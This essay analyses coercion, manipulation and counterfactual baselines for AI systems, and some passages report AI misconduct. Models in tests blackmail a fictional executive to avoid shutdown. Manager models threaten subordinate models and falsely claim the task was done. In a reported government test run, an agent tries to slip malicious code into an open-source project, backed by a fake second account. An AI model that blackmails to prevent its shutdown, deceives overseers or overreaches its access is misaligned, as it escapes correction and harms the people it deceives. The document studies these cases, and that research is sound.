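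The company needn't have planned any of this. Suppose its assistant earns a reward for each minute she spends with it. Each month it can either help with the novel or make conversation. Help keeps her for 20 minutes an evening. Conversation keeps her for only 15 in the first month, but by the end of that month it has changed her, and from then on it keeps her for 60. A system that maximises each month's minutes separately always chooses to help, because 20 is more than 15. A system that maximises the total over two months compares $20+20=40$ with $15+60=75$ and chooses conversation, because the minutes gained once she has changed outweigh those lost in the first month.

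Researchers study such cases with causal influence diagrams, causal models that mark a system's decisions and rewards. A system has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its decision through that thing to its reward. Here the path runs through her preferences. Carroll and colleagues report that Evans and Kasirzadeh drew such a diagram for a simple recommender that uses reinforcement learning, meaning it learns from the rewards its actions bring over time, and found that it has an incentive to influence what users prefer. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues wrote that YouTube, Meta and other platforms seemed to be considering such long-term objectives, partly to reduce clickbait.

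A system's incentive to manipulate people does not prove that it does so. Carroll and colleagues cite evidence that changes to recommender algorithms affect users' moods, beliefs and preferences, but say it is hard to establish that any particular recommender has manipulated people. Outside researchers rarely get access to the systems, and the companies don't want to publish such a finding.

Designers can try to weaken the incentive by penalising the system for influencing people. They can also train it on a deliberately false model in which its outputs have no effect on some parts of the user's state, so that it can't plan to change them. Some researchers estimate how people's preferences would have developed without the system, called "natural shifts", and use these as the baseline. This is better than treating every change as harmful, since people's preferences change anyway.

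But someone has to decide what "without the system" means. It could mean a feed of random posts, a feed with the newest posts first, a rival's platform, or no platform at all. Carroll and colleagues also ask what to say if people's natural shifts would have made them more polarised. Against that baseline, a system that left those shifts alone would count as harmless, and one that reduced them would count as interfering.

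### Having options and being able to choose

People making the biggest decisions of their lives often have no settled preferences for an assistant to satisfy or distort. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that the number of options such a person has is the wrong thing to count.

Ji borrows the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big decisions that transform a person and can't easily be undone, and that she makes knowing what life she is giving up. Ullmann-Margalit contrasted opting with converting, in which something pushes a person into a new outlook, and with drifting, in which she takes one small step after another without noticing what she has committed herself to. In Ji's "illusion of opting", an AI system makes a person appear to have a real choice while she in fact converts or drifts. Ji stresses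 that this can happen to someone who has plenty of options and feels no pressure.

Ji opens with the case of a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised them for months, then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and told him where to meet an agent. The meeting never happened. He printed more than five hundred pages of the chats and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

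The man believed in a contract that didn't exist. The gap between perceived and actual options already covers this, so his case doesn't require a new concept. Ji's other case is more useful. A student chooses computer science when AI seems to make the degree very valuable, and the same technology then reorganises the junior jobs she was aiming for. Nobody has lied to her. If an assistant ranked forty careers for her and she chose the top one, she probably had more options than her grandparents did. But she may have lacked the ability to question the ranking, try things out and change her mind. Ji calls this ability "meta-capacity" and wants people to judge AI systems by whether they protect it.

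It is hard to tell when a system weakens this ability to choose. Ji accepts that families, teachers and markets always shape what people aspire to, and thinks the particular danger of AI is that it compresses this slow process into a quick, closed path. Ji gives no measurements of this. It is also unclear which alternative we should compare the ranking with. It may have made the student worse at choosing if she would otherwise have talked to three good teachers and an aunt in the industry, but better if she would have had nobody to talk to. Ji worries most about people with few trusted guides, because they may rely on the assistant's advice alone, but they are also the people who would have had the least help without it.

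We still need a baseline, but now to compare how people reason about their options. A researcher could ask whether students who used the assistant can name a serious alternative to their plan, say what counts against the plan, and say what would make them drop it. These are close to the questions Ji proposes for evaluating such systems. Ji also calls for "counterfactual reparation", which would include records of the assumptions behind a recommendation and second chances for people whom it misled. This also requires a baseline, because to restore the opportunities someone lost, an institution would have to estimate which ones she would otherwise have had.

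### Power that nobody uses

Now suppose the storage company never threatens or manipulates anyone. Nearly everyone in the country uses its assistant for mail, payments and proof of identity, and moving to another service takes months. The terms of use let the company close any account without giving a reason, although it has never done so. A journalist with an account decides not to write an article about the company in case it closes the account.

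The company hasn't proposed anything to her, so we can't measure how much worse off she would be if she refused. She may well be better off than she would be with no such service. Yet she has dropped a story because of what the company could do to her.

Coercer-focused accounts concern the company's side of the relationship. Scott Anderson defends one, known as the enforcement approach, in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*. He argues that Nozick's conditions don't explain why threats work. Once a victim has refused, carrying out the threat usually leaves the coercer worse off. A rational victim should therefore ignore the threat, and a rational coercer, expecting this, should not bother to make it. Threats work anyway because coercers tend to have much more power than their victims. If a gunman can easily do terrible harm, nobody wants to refuse him and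 rely on his being perfectly rational.

On this view, to threaten someone is already to use power over them. Bluffs depend on other people's power. A robber with a fake pistol relies on what real gunmen have done, and if too many robbers carried fakes, victims would stop believing any of them. For Anderson, it doesn't matter whether the victim would have complied anyway. Most people would mostly obey the criminal law without its penalties, but he thinks it still constrains them.

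Grant Lamond's account, as Anderson presents it, also starts from the coercer but concentrates on his intention. A coercive threat has three features:

- The consequence is unwelcome to the person who receives the threat.
- The person making the threat proposes the consequence *because* it is unwelcome.
- He commits himself to bringing it about if she doesn't do as he demands.

Anderson objects that trivial threats can have all three features and still be merely rude. He also thinks coercion doesn't require commitment, since a bluffer isn't committed to carrying out his threat, and a very powerful person may not have decided what he will do if someone defies him.

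Neither account clearly implies that the company coerces the journalist. The company hasn't proposed anything unwelcome, so it doesn't meet Lamond's conditions. For Anderson, coercion is a *use* of power, which is different from merely having it. He counts a sign that reads "trespassers will be shot" as coercion aimed at everyone, so terms of use that threatened critics with losing their accounts might qualify, but this company's terms demand nothing. Anderson also models coercion on force and violence. He says that economic power is probably among the next most important kinds of power, but doesn't work out how far his account extends to it.

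Lovett comes closer to explaining what is wrong. He isn't defining coercion. He asks why it is wrong, and answers that it subordinates people, as a master subordinates a slave. One person subordinates another by having much more power over her than she has over him, even briefly. Power here means the ability to affect what someone does. If $x$ is something the company might want from the journalist, its power grows with the difference

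$$P(x\mid\text{it tries to get }x)-P(x\mid\text{it doesn't try}).$$

This is also a counterfactual comparison, but it concerns what the company *could* bring about, so it can be large even when the company does nothing.

One objection to this is that a mugger who walks past with his gun hidden could rob you just as easily as one who has drawn it, but only the one with the drawn gun coerces you. Lovett replies that power also depends on how much its holder must risk or give up to use it. To draw the gun, the mugger has to risk going to prison or finding that his victim is armed. Once he has drawn it, he has already taken those risks and further orders add very little to them, so his power is much greater.

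Lovett tests the idea on a king who beheads anyone who displeases him and whom nobody dares resist. The king tells his jester to make him laugh or die. Since the king can make threats freely, this one adds nothing to his power, so Lovett thinks it makes little or no moral difference. The king was already wronging the jester by holding such power over him. Some readers will feel that the threat makes the jester's position much worse. Lovett says his argument requires only that this not be obvious.

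Whether the company is more like the king or the mugger then depends on how much it would lose by using its power. If a regulator would fine it heavily for closing a critic's account, and thousands of customers would leave in protest, it is like the mugger with his gun still hidden. If nobody would notice, it is like the king. Lovett mostly discusses threats of violence, and losing an account is less serious than being killed, but how much the powerful party would lose by acting matters in both cases.

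People can also waive their claim against subordination, as students do when they join a class. Lovett adds that a waiver is valid only if the person has decent alternatives, and that it is never permanent. If the journalist signed up when there were ten good services and now there is only one, her old agreement does little to justify the company's power over her. The company also can't excuse that power as unavoidable, because it could make leaving easy or give up its right to close accounts without a reason.

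Republican theories of freedom, of which Philip Pettit's is the most influential, go further. As Lovett describes Pettit's view, someone dominates you whenever he has power over you, even if you have just as much over him. Lovett thinks this can't be right, because two people who love each other can each devastate the other without either dominating. The disagreement doesn't affect the journalist's case, because the journalist has no comparable power over the company. Its customers could ruin it if they all left together, but Anderson says resistance movements are rare because they are hard to coordinate and their members make heavy sacrifices before they succeed, and the same applies to the customers.

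A defender of structural definitions can adopt part of this by listing what the journalist can do *whatever the company decides*. A list of her options today includes both publishing the article and keeping her account. The new list leaves out that combination, because she can do both only if the company lets her. This replaces a single baseline with a range of situations, one for each thing the company might do. The range needs a limit, since a neighbour could burn her house down and nobody would say that he dominates her. Lovett supplies one by considering what someone would suffer for using their power, since the neighbour would go to prison.

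### Whether an AI system can intend to coerce

Whether Lamond's condition about intention is met depends on why someone proposes an unwelcome consequence. If an AI assistant composed the message about deleting the files, it is unclear whether that question has an answer.

Some researchers define intent in ways that don't require a human mind. Carroll and colleagues describe a definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, a system intends an action if it performed it, could have done something else, and had no better alternative according to its own utility function and model of the world. Henry Ashton, drawing on criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. An assistant that is rewarded for each contact users share, and has learned that deletion warnings lead them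 to share more, might meet both definitions. This is hard to establish for a language model because nobody can simply read off how it represents the world.

Both definitions could also show that the assistant meant to get the contacts, but not that it chose deletion because the customer would hate it, as Lamond's condition requires. One could test for that by varying how much users would mind losing their files. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant threatens to delete the files of 30 of every 100 users without a backup but only 2 of every 100 with one, although storing the files costs the same in both groups. That would suggest that the threats depend on how unwelcome deletion is.

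Kenton and others define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently, which suggests another test. Researchers could retrain the assistant among users who ignore threats but share their contacts when it thanks them. If the assistant then stopped making threats, it would be reasonable to conclude that it had made them for their effect.

A sceptic can answer that this shows a function, not an intention. Some moths have wing markings that look like eyes because such markings frighten birds, but the moths don't intend anything by them. How much this matters depends on why the account includes intention. For Lamond, a deliberate proposal to disadvantage someone needs a justification. An assistant may not be the kind of thing that can owe anyone a justification, but the company that trains and runs it can.

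If no AI system can meet an intention condition, then on Lamond's account the assistant coerces nobody, however many people give in to it, unless someone at the company meant it to make threats. Its messages would be more like the bad weather in Lovett's example of a hiker who is lost on a freezing night and can start a fire only by burning the money in her wallet. She loses the money just as she would to a mugger, but the cold doesn't subordinate her, because nobody can have a social relationship with the weather.

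Unlike the weather, a coercer can pick out the people who have no backup, try a harsher warning on those who ignored the first one, and come back the following week to those who gave in. Anderson uses features like these to distinguish coercers from natural disasters, and an AI system could have all of them without intending anything. He also argues that it is degrading to be at the mercy of another person's will, but this may not apply to an AI system.

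A definition of manipulation could also require less than intention. Marcia Baron, as discussed by Carroll and colleagues, argues that a manipulator needn't be aware of any intent to manipulate, as long as he has an aim and is reckless about how he achieves it. By that standard, a company that rewards its assistant for collecting contacts and never checks the messages is at fault even if nobody intended a threat. In financial law, according to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

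Dropping intent altogether also has a drawback. A system that tries out messages at random while it is learning might threaten one customer with deletion and never do it again. Carroll and colleagues think it is too strict to call such an accident manipulation, and a regulator would have good reason to treat it differently from a million threats that the system had learned to make. Under a structural definition, however, the accidental threat counts the same as each of the learned ones, because the customer faced the same choice.

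## AI systems that threaten people or control what they can choose

In 2024, taxonomies of AI influence treated coercion by AI systems as largely hypothetical. Since then, researchers have recorded models blackmailing fictional executives and threatening other models, and an agent in a government test tried to get malicious code past a real programmer. People also use software to take options away from each other, sometimes without sending a message that looks like a threat.

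### Blackmail in fictional companies

In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues ran the best-known tests with Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They put models from several developers in charge of email at invented companies. In one scenario, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Many models wrote to him threatening to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. All five models now have successors.

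If the executive refuses, other people learn about the affair. On the predicted baseline they would not have learned about it, because the model had no reason to tell anyone until it sought something from him. The bargaining definition gives the same result, because revealing the affair would not help the model if it couldn't affect his decision.

The proposal is also a threat on the moral baseline, though this is less obvious. A system that handles a company's email presumably should not pass on private messages, so exposing the affair would leave the executive worse off than he ought to be. This holds even if he has no right to keep the affair secret and a friend who told his wife would do nothing wrong.

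The executive could lose his marriage and perhaps his job, which meets most of the thresholds for coercion. Wertheimer's question, whether the victim is entitled to give in, is harder to answer. Most people would sympathise with an executive who gave in, but cancelling the shutdown would leave the AI in charge of the company's email, where it could blackmail his colleagues too.

Nobody gives in to the threat, because the executive in the scenario doesn't exist. Under Nozick's conditions for coercion, the model has therefore only attempted it. In Lamond's terms, the tests measure coerciveness, a quality of the attempt. A rate of 96% means that the model made the threat in 96% of runs. It doesn't measure how many real executives would comply.

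It is also unclear who the coercer is. The company deployed the model but was itself threatened, and the developer had nothing to gain from the threat either. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a study of AI agents whose companies want them to hide crimes, describes the tests by Lynch and colleagues as measuring whether agents would turn against people who were defending legitimate company interests. In its own scenarios, the agent instead serves the company by acting against the law. If an agent in that position threatened a whistleblower, the company would benefit and would be the obvious candidate for the coercer. In the blackmail scenario only the model stands to gain, so either the model is the coercer or nobody is. Which is true depends on whether coercion requires an intention that a model may not have.

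### Threats between AI systems

Later tests have replaced the human target with another model. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* presents Manager Coercion Bench, a test in which a manager model has to deal with a subordinate model that refuses to do a task. The test records whether the manager threatens the subordinate and whether it then lies about the result.

Anthropic's models neither escalated to threats nor falsely claimed success. Every model from the other developers threatened the subordinate, and Grok and Gemini also falsely claimed that the subordinate had completed the task. This suggests that a model's tendency to threaten depends a good deal on how its developer trains it. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), the share of transcripts with conditional threats also varied widely between models, from none to nearly all.

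The models from other developers were highly coercive when the test cast them as a subordinate's manager instead of a peer. But this framing also made models more likely to treat the scenario as a possible test. Some may have been playing the harsh boss that the scenario seemed to call for, so it's hard to know how they would behave in an ordinary office.

These exchanges have the form of a threat, but to apply the threat test we have to know how well the target would fare if it refused. We could estimate what a human employee would lose, but it isn't clear that anything can go better or worse for a subordinate model. If nothing can, the manager's message is a threat only in form. It would still be worrying, because a model that writes such messages to other models might also write them to people.

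Agents that act for people will receive threats as well as make them. Oesterheld and colleagues gave agents a surrogate goal, so that they would respond to threats to burn money as they would to ordinary threats. A model first decided whether a message contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model translated it into an ordinary threat and answered the translation in a fresh context. Without the fresh context, the model could have reasoned that burning money doesn't hurt the person it works for, and refused more readily than it would refuse an ordinary threat. If the other side expected that, it would go back to threatening real harm, so the arrangement works only if the other side believes the agent will treat both threats alike.

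Oesterheld and colleagues also tested the agents when nobody was making such a threat. In some scenarios, money was at risk of burning for unrelated reasons, and an agent that had learned to treat any burning of money as bad would waste its owner's resources. In others, somebody threatened to do something that mattered to neither the surrogate goal nor the original one. The translation method had the fewest side effects, because it gives the usual response to any message that its first step doesn't flag. Plain instructions and further training both had strong unwanted effects in some of the evaluations.

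The experiments compare responses to two kinds of threat, so they don't settle how often an agent should give in to either.

### The reviewer who did not exist

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported the first case in this section with a real human target. In July 2026, it ran a simulated hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of these runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

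In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It presented the code as a fix for a crash and used invented names to email the project's two maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. Willison (2026) relays in *Incident Report*, a blog post about AISI's technical paper, that the agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of its challenge.

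A student at the University of Texas at Dallas then warned that the code contained malware, as SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports. The agent denied it and, from a second account, claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that they would look independent, and it then publicly thanked its other account for the "independent verification". The maintainer rejected the code.

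Going by the published accounts, the agent's proposal to the maintainer was not a threat. AISI says the agent used its fake identities to "pressure" him, which sounds like coercion, but the accounts mention no penalty for refusing. If he refused, his project would be as it was before the agent arrived, so he would be no worse off than on the predicted baseline. He would be no worse off than on the moral baseline either, because nobody owed him a malicious contribution.

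The agent's act is much better described as deception, because it tried to make the maintainer's worst option look attractive without changing any of his options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accepting the code would have been worth −50 to him and the false review was meant to make him expect +5. If he had believed the review, he would have overestimated the value of accepting the code by 55.

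The maintainer also faced some social pressure, since a volunteer who holds out against two apparent colleagues may worry about seeming stubborn or rude. That worry is a small disadvantage of refusing, but it depended on deceiving him into believing that two people agreed. If the second account had instead said it would accuse him of neglecting security unless he approved the change, he would have faced a penalty for refusing, however many people he thought he was dealing with.

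The attack on the student's credibility wasn't a threat either, because the agent didn't make it conditional on anything he did. But if people had believed the second account, he would have been worse off than if it had said nothing, so the attack would have harmed him under the counterfactual definition.

Responsibility is easier to divide here than in the blackmail tests. AISI says it never instructed the agent to deceive anyone. But it deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it accepts that these choices helped make the incident possible. Without internet access, no message would have reached the maintainer. Mistakes in the set-up of some runs led agents to conclude they couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means, but agents in other runs misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

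AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but cautions that it observed few such events and that the conditions differed from public use. AISI doesn't know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent's understanding matters when deciding whether to blame it, but doesn't change the options the maintainer had.

### A definition based on what people are able to do

The threat test compares situations on a single scale, $V$, which has to combine money, privacy, health and everything else. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) avoids using a single scale by defining coercion in terms of capabilities, the things a person is really able to do and be. It draws on the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. On this approach, a free library adds little to the capabilities of someone who can't read or can't get there.

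Let $x$ stand for the resources a person uses, $c$ for her own characteristics, such as eyesight and skills, and $s$ for the society she lives in, including its bus routes and its customs. Each way $f$ of using her resources leads to a way of living, $f(x;s,c)$. Her freedom is the set of all the ways of living open to her:

$$Q=\{\,f(x;s,c) : x\in\mathcal X,\; f\in F\,\},$$

where $\mathcal X$ contains the resources she can get and $F$ the ways she can use them. For London and Heidari, one person coerces another if he uses force, or threatens to make her worse off, so that she chooses from a restricted set. What he threatens is to replace $Q$ with a set $Q'$ that she regards as worse in some respect, and he must have no independent right to do so.

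The last requirement makes the definition moralised. London and Heidari don't apply it consistently. They say that prison officials may coerce inmates without wronging them, because the officials have a prior right to restrain them. But as the definition is worded, officials with that right don't coerce anyone. Edmundson likewise says that enforcing just laws isn't coercive.

London and Heidari then give two conditions that any permissible interaction must meet. The first uses a floor. Nussbaum lists ten basic capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation and control over one's environment, and each has a minimum level. Let $Q^*$ be the part of $Q$ that reaches all ten minimums. If the person had at least one such way of living before the interaction, she must still have one afterwards:

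$$Q^{*\prime}\neq\varnothing.$$

The second condition concerns her own goals. Let $v(b)$ be a list of scores that shows how well a way of living $b$ serves each of them. Her best options, $M$, are those that no other option beats, where beating means doing at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. After the interaction, she must have a replacement for each of them that is at least as good on every goal:

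$$\forall b\in M\;\; \exists b'\in Q' :\; v(b')\succeq v(b).$$

### Ransomware and the job platform

Ransomware is software that locks people out of their own files until they pay. Suppose it locks a photographer's archive and the attacker demands $2,000. Before the attack, she scored 8 for savings and 9 for her archive. Now she can pay, which gives her (6, 9), or refuse, which gives her (8, 0). Neither option is at least as good as (8, 9) on both goals, so the attack violates the second condition. This comparison doesn't require putting a dollar value on the archive. The attacker had no right to lock the files, so this is coercion under London and Heidari's definition, as they intend.

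The first condition is less helpful, because it concerns what the victim can still do after the threat, and she can usually comply. If the photographer can pay $2,000 and go on living decently, $Q^*$ isn't empty. Nor is it empty for a robbery victim who can hand over her wallet and walk home. London and Heidari expect coercion to violate the condition often, because a threat that works usually involves something terrible, but a threat usually doesn't push someone below a basic minimum unless it is carried out.

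Ransomware is also a problem for the simple threat test, because the attacker has normally locked the files before the victim reads his demand. If the baseline is her situation just before she reads it, refusing leaves her no worse off, so by this test the demand is an offer. The case resembles that of Zimmerman's kidnapper, who abandons a man on a beach and then offers him a bad job. The baseline has to be her situation before the attack, either because we remove everything the attacker did or because she is entitled to her files. An attacker who also says he will publish the photographs is making a threat even by the later baseline. A recent backup would again remove most of the pressure to pay to unlock the files.

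London and Heidari's other example is a job platform. They suggest that as job openings move online, a firm that controls access to them could demand more and more private data from applicants. Suppose a woman could once find a suitable job without giving up her privacy, scoring 7 for her career and 9 for privacy. Employers then move all their openings to one platform. If she shares her data, she gets (7, 3), and if she refuses, she gets (2, 9). Neither option replaces (7, 9), so the second condition fails.

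Now suppose she never had access to those openings. She used to hear only about local jobs, at (4, 9), and she can still hear about them. The platform adds (7, 3) and takes nothing away, so the condition holds, although the firm makes the same demand and she will probably give in to it. The capability account replaces $V$ with a set of options, but it still needs a baseline. London and Heidari use the person's *initial* freedom, and here someone has to decide whether that means her freedom before or after the openings moved.

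The firm can add that employers moved the openings and that it may set the terms for using its own website. If it has that right, it isn't coercing her under London and Heidari's definition, however her options have changed. Their example seems most persuasive when the firm itself changes the terms after applicants have come to depend on it. London and Heidari point out that relying on a system for something important makes a person vulnerable to it even if she chose to use it.

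The second condition also seems too strict. Suppose the platform helped the woman so much that sharing her data gave her (10, 8), while (7, 9) was no longer available. Most people would be delighted with the change, but she has lost one point of privacy and has no option that is as good as (7, 9) on both goals. Read literally, the condition would also forbid a shop from raising its prices if someone's plans depended on what it sells and she couldn't buy it as cheaply elsewhere. London and Heidari refuse to weigh one goal against another, which in effect sets the threshold at zero for each.

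### Hidden alternatives

A search engine or recommender system can steer people without demanding anything. Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to find him a loan. Nine lenders would accept him, but the assistant lists only the five that pay its owner a commission, and the cheapest lender isn't among them. Nothing happens to him if he ignores the list, so there is no threat to compare with a baseline.

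London and Heidari classify this as deception, which for them includes keeping someone unaware of an option. But their formalism makes deception harder to distinguish from coercion than it seems. They count information as a resource, including information about job openings, so hiding the cheapest lender takes a resource away from the man. He may then lose a way of living from $Q$, just as if the lender had closed. Since deception and coercion can shrink the set of options in the same way, the use of force or threats must be what distinguishes coercion.

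The loss is simple to estimate once we choose a baseline. If the man borrows at 9% and would have borrowed at 6% had he seen all nine lenders, the short list cost him three percentage points a year. If he would otherwise have gone to his own bank and paid 11%, the list saved him two points. The first comparison seems right if the assistant claims to search the whole market, and the second if we want to know whether he was wise to use the assistant.

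Every list leaves something out, and a search engine that returned every page on the web would be useless. An omission looks like deception when it favours the company and the user would be surprised to learn of it. We can't tell a biased list from a merely short one from what the user saw and what he would otherwise have chosen alone.

### An assistant that refuses

An assistant can also restrict what people do by declining to help. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, imagine a personal assistant that won't let its user buy meat because its rules forbid it. They ask whether such rules coerce people who don't share the values behind them.

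Their answer depends on what alternatives the user has. If she can easily buy the meat herself or use an assistant with different rules, she is not being coerced, just as a supermarket that sells only vegan food does not coerce its customers. If the assistant has become the standard way to shop, by law or in practice, and she could get meat only with great difficulty, she may well be coerced. Steingrüber and Baum hold that the primary coercer would then be whoever sets the assistant's rules. The assistant is only the means, as a bank account can be when an abusive partner restricts someone's use of it.

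This isn't coercion in Nozick's sense, because the assistant doesn't propose to do anything to the user if she disobeys. Steingrüber and Baum use a broader notion, on which someone with coercive power can restrict other people's freedom to act as they want. They observe that a self-driving car with a built-in speed limit makes its passenger go slower without ordering her to. That is closer to force than to a threat, so whether a refusing assistant can coerce depends partly on whether force counts as coercion.

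Their test resembles a threshold. Let $b$ be the situation in which the assistant does as she asks. The refusal costs her

$$V(b)-\max\{V(\text{go elsewhere}),\,V(\text{go without})\}.$$

This is close to zero if the butcher is next door, and the full value of the meat to her if shops take orders only through the assistant. Steingrüber and Baum describe the two ends of this range, where she can switch "without much ado" and where switching has a great opportunity cost. They don't say what to conclude about cases in between, such as when moving her accounts to a rival would take her a weekend.

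How much a user loses when an assistant refuses a request also depends on people who have nothing to do with the assistant. Suppose one company's assistant refuses to buy meat, a rival's assistant will buy it, and the rival goes out of business. The first company now meets the test for coercion without having changed anything. Zimmerman would ask whether it *prevented* its user from buying meat or merely declined to help, and here declining seems the better description. The company would look more responsible if it had bought its rival to close it, or persuaded the shops to stop serving people directly.

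Several companies can also restrict people together. Suppose three companies' AI assistants handle all shopping, and all three refuse to buy meat. If we imagine that one company never existed, as in Frankfurt's test, its customer still can't buy meat, so that company doesn't seem to have made her worse off. If we keep the company and remove only its rule, she can buy meat. The second comparison seems better, since her complaint is about the rule. But it also implies that each company fully restricts her, even though she would be no better off if that company had never existed.

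Steingrüber and Baum ask more broadly whether the public, instead of experts, should decide what values AI systems follow. One argument for a public vote is that it would prevent *illegitimate* coercion. They reply that keeping several assistants with different rules available would prevent such coercion whoever wrote the rules. This reply fits the structural view well, because a vote might justify a ban on buying meat but wouldn't give the outvoted user any more options than a ban by experts would.

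### Where the definitions disagree

The table assumes that the victims have no easy way out, such as a backup or a rival service.

| Case | Compared with the predicted baseline | Compared with the moral baseline | London and Heidari's definition | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model blackmails an executive | Threat | Threat, if the model owed him confidentiality | Restricts his options, but the coercer must be human | The model, or nobody |
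| Agent invents a reviewer | No threat | No threat | Deception | The agent, with AISI and the developer as possible contributors |
| Ransomware | Offer once the files are locked, threat from before the attack | Threat | Coercion | The attacker |
| Job platform demands private data | Threat if applicants could otherwise get the jobs without sharing it | Depends on what applicants are entitled to | Coercion, if the firm has no right to set such terms | The firm, perhaps with the employers |
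| Assistant hides the cheapest lender | No threat | No threat | Deception | The assistant's owner |
| Assistant refuses to buy meat | No threat, since it proposes no penalty | Depends on whether users are entitled to its help | Coercion only if refusing counts as force and the company has no right to refuse | Whoever sets the rules, for Steingrüber and Baum |

The first row contains a disagreement about whether an AI system can coerce someone. London and Heidari define coercion as something one agent does to another, and they use "agent" only for human beings. Under their definition, an AI system can restrict people's options but can't itself be the coercer. This works for ransomware, which always has a human attacker behind it. But it gives an awkward result for the blackmail scenario, where the executive receives a clear threat that doesn't count as coercion because no human being made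 it.

The disagreements about ransomware, the job platform and the refusing assistant have another cause. In each case, the person loses an option before anyone makes a demand, or without anyone making one. Nozick's conditions cover losses that someone proposes to cause, so they work well for the blackmail but badly for a company that already controls the only way to find work. A definition based on the whole set of options counts such a company as coercive, but it also counts a shop that raises its prices. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the alternatives disappeared, which a comparison of the options before and after doesn't show.

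## Measuring whether an AI system changed a choice

Suppose the storage company's assistant suggests that a customer share her contacts, and she does. She might have shared them anyway, and nobody can observe what she would have done without the suggestion. For a large group of customers, a randomised experiment can estimate how many would have shared their contacts without it.

The experimenter tosses a coin for each customer and shows the suggestion only to those who get heads. Apart from the suggestion, the two groups differ only by chance, and in large groups those differences mostly cancel out. The behavior of customers who don't see the suggestion is therefore a good estimate of how the others would have behaved without it. If 30% share their contacts without the suggestion and 40% share them with it, the suggestion raised the rate by 10 percentage points.

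### From the group to one person

This doesn't mean that the suggestion changed the choices of exactly 10 customers in 100. It may also have annoyed some people who would otherwise have shared. Out of every 100 customers, let

- $a$ share whether or not they see the suggestion,
- $n$ refuse whether or not they see it,
- $t$ share only if they see it, so it moves them towards sharing,
- $m$ share only if they don't see it, so it moves them away.

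Without the suggestion, $a+m$ customers share. With it, $a+t$ do. So the experiment gives two equations:

$$a+m=30,\qquad a+t=40.$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives $t-m=10$. Since $m$ can't be negative, $t$ is at least 10. Since $a$ can't be negative either, $t$ is at most 40 and $m$ at most 30:

$$10\le t\le 40,\qquad 0\le m\le 30.$$

| Out of 100 customers | If the suggestion puts nobody off | If it puts off as many as possible |
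|---|---|---|
| Share either way | 30 | 0 |
| Refuse either way | 60 | 30 |
| Moved towards sharing | 10 | 40 |
| Moved away from sharing | 0 | 30 |

The suggestion changes 10 choices in one column and 70 in the other, but an experiment would give the same two percentages in both cases, even with a million customers. Trials of medicines have the same limitation, so they couldn't reveal how many patients each treatment harmed.

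For any message, let $p_0$ be the share of people who choose an option without it and $p_1$ the share who choose it with it. The share who would choose the option with the message but not without it lies between $\max\{0,\,p_1-p_0\}$ and $\min\{p_1,\,1-p_0\}$. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published a more general version of these limits in 2000. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains that the limits require no assumptions about how the cause produces its effect.

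We can use the same figures to assess a single customer who saw the suggestion and shared. Of every 100 customers who see it, 40 share, and the suggestion made the difference for between 10 and 40 of them. If we know nothing else about her, the probability that she would not have shared without it is between 25% and 100%. Statisticians call this the probability of necessity. *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies* (2023) describes it as the probability that the outcome is attributable to the exposure.

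The range narrows to a single number if we assume that the suggestion never puts anyone off. Then $m$ is 0, so $t$ is exactly 10 and the probability for the customer who shared is 25%. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) mentions this kind of assumption, called monotonicity, and adds that combining experiments with observations of ordinary behaviour also narrows such ranges. But monotonicity is risky to assume about persuasion, because people often resent being pushed.

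A safer way is to measure something about the customers that the suggestion can't affect. According to *Causes of Effects* (2021), this normally narrows the limits because people within each subgroup vary less. Suppose half the customers have strict privacy settings. None of them share without the suggestion and 20% share with it, while 60% of the other half share in both conditions. The overall rates are still 30% and 40%. But the suggestion can't have put off anyone with strict settings, since none of them would have shared without it, and it can have put off at most 40% of the others. It therefore put off at most 20% of all customers, compared with a limit of 30% from the overall rates alone.

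### Persuasion, and what to compare it with

An experiment's result also depends on what the comparison group receives. The group could get nothing, a page to read, or a conversation with a skilled person, and the same AI system would have a different measured effect in each case.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several frontier models with human persuaders in four experiments, which included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to exchange text messages with an AI system or a person who argued for the proposal, or with a chatbot that discussed something unrelated to politics. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a human. After the conversation, which typically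 lasted 14 minutes, they rated the proposal again.

The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points more than the unrelated chat did. The human persuaders had smaller effects.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the unrelated chat | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
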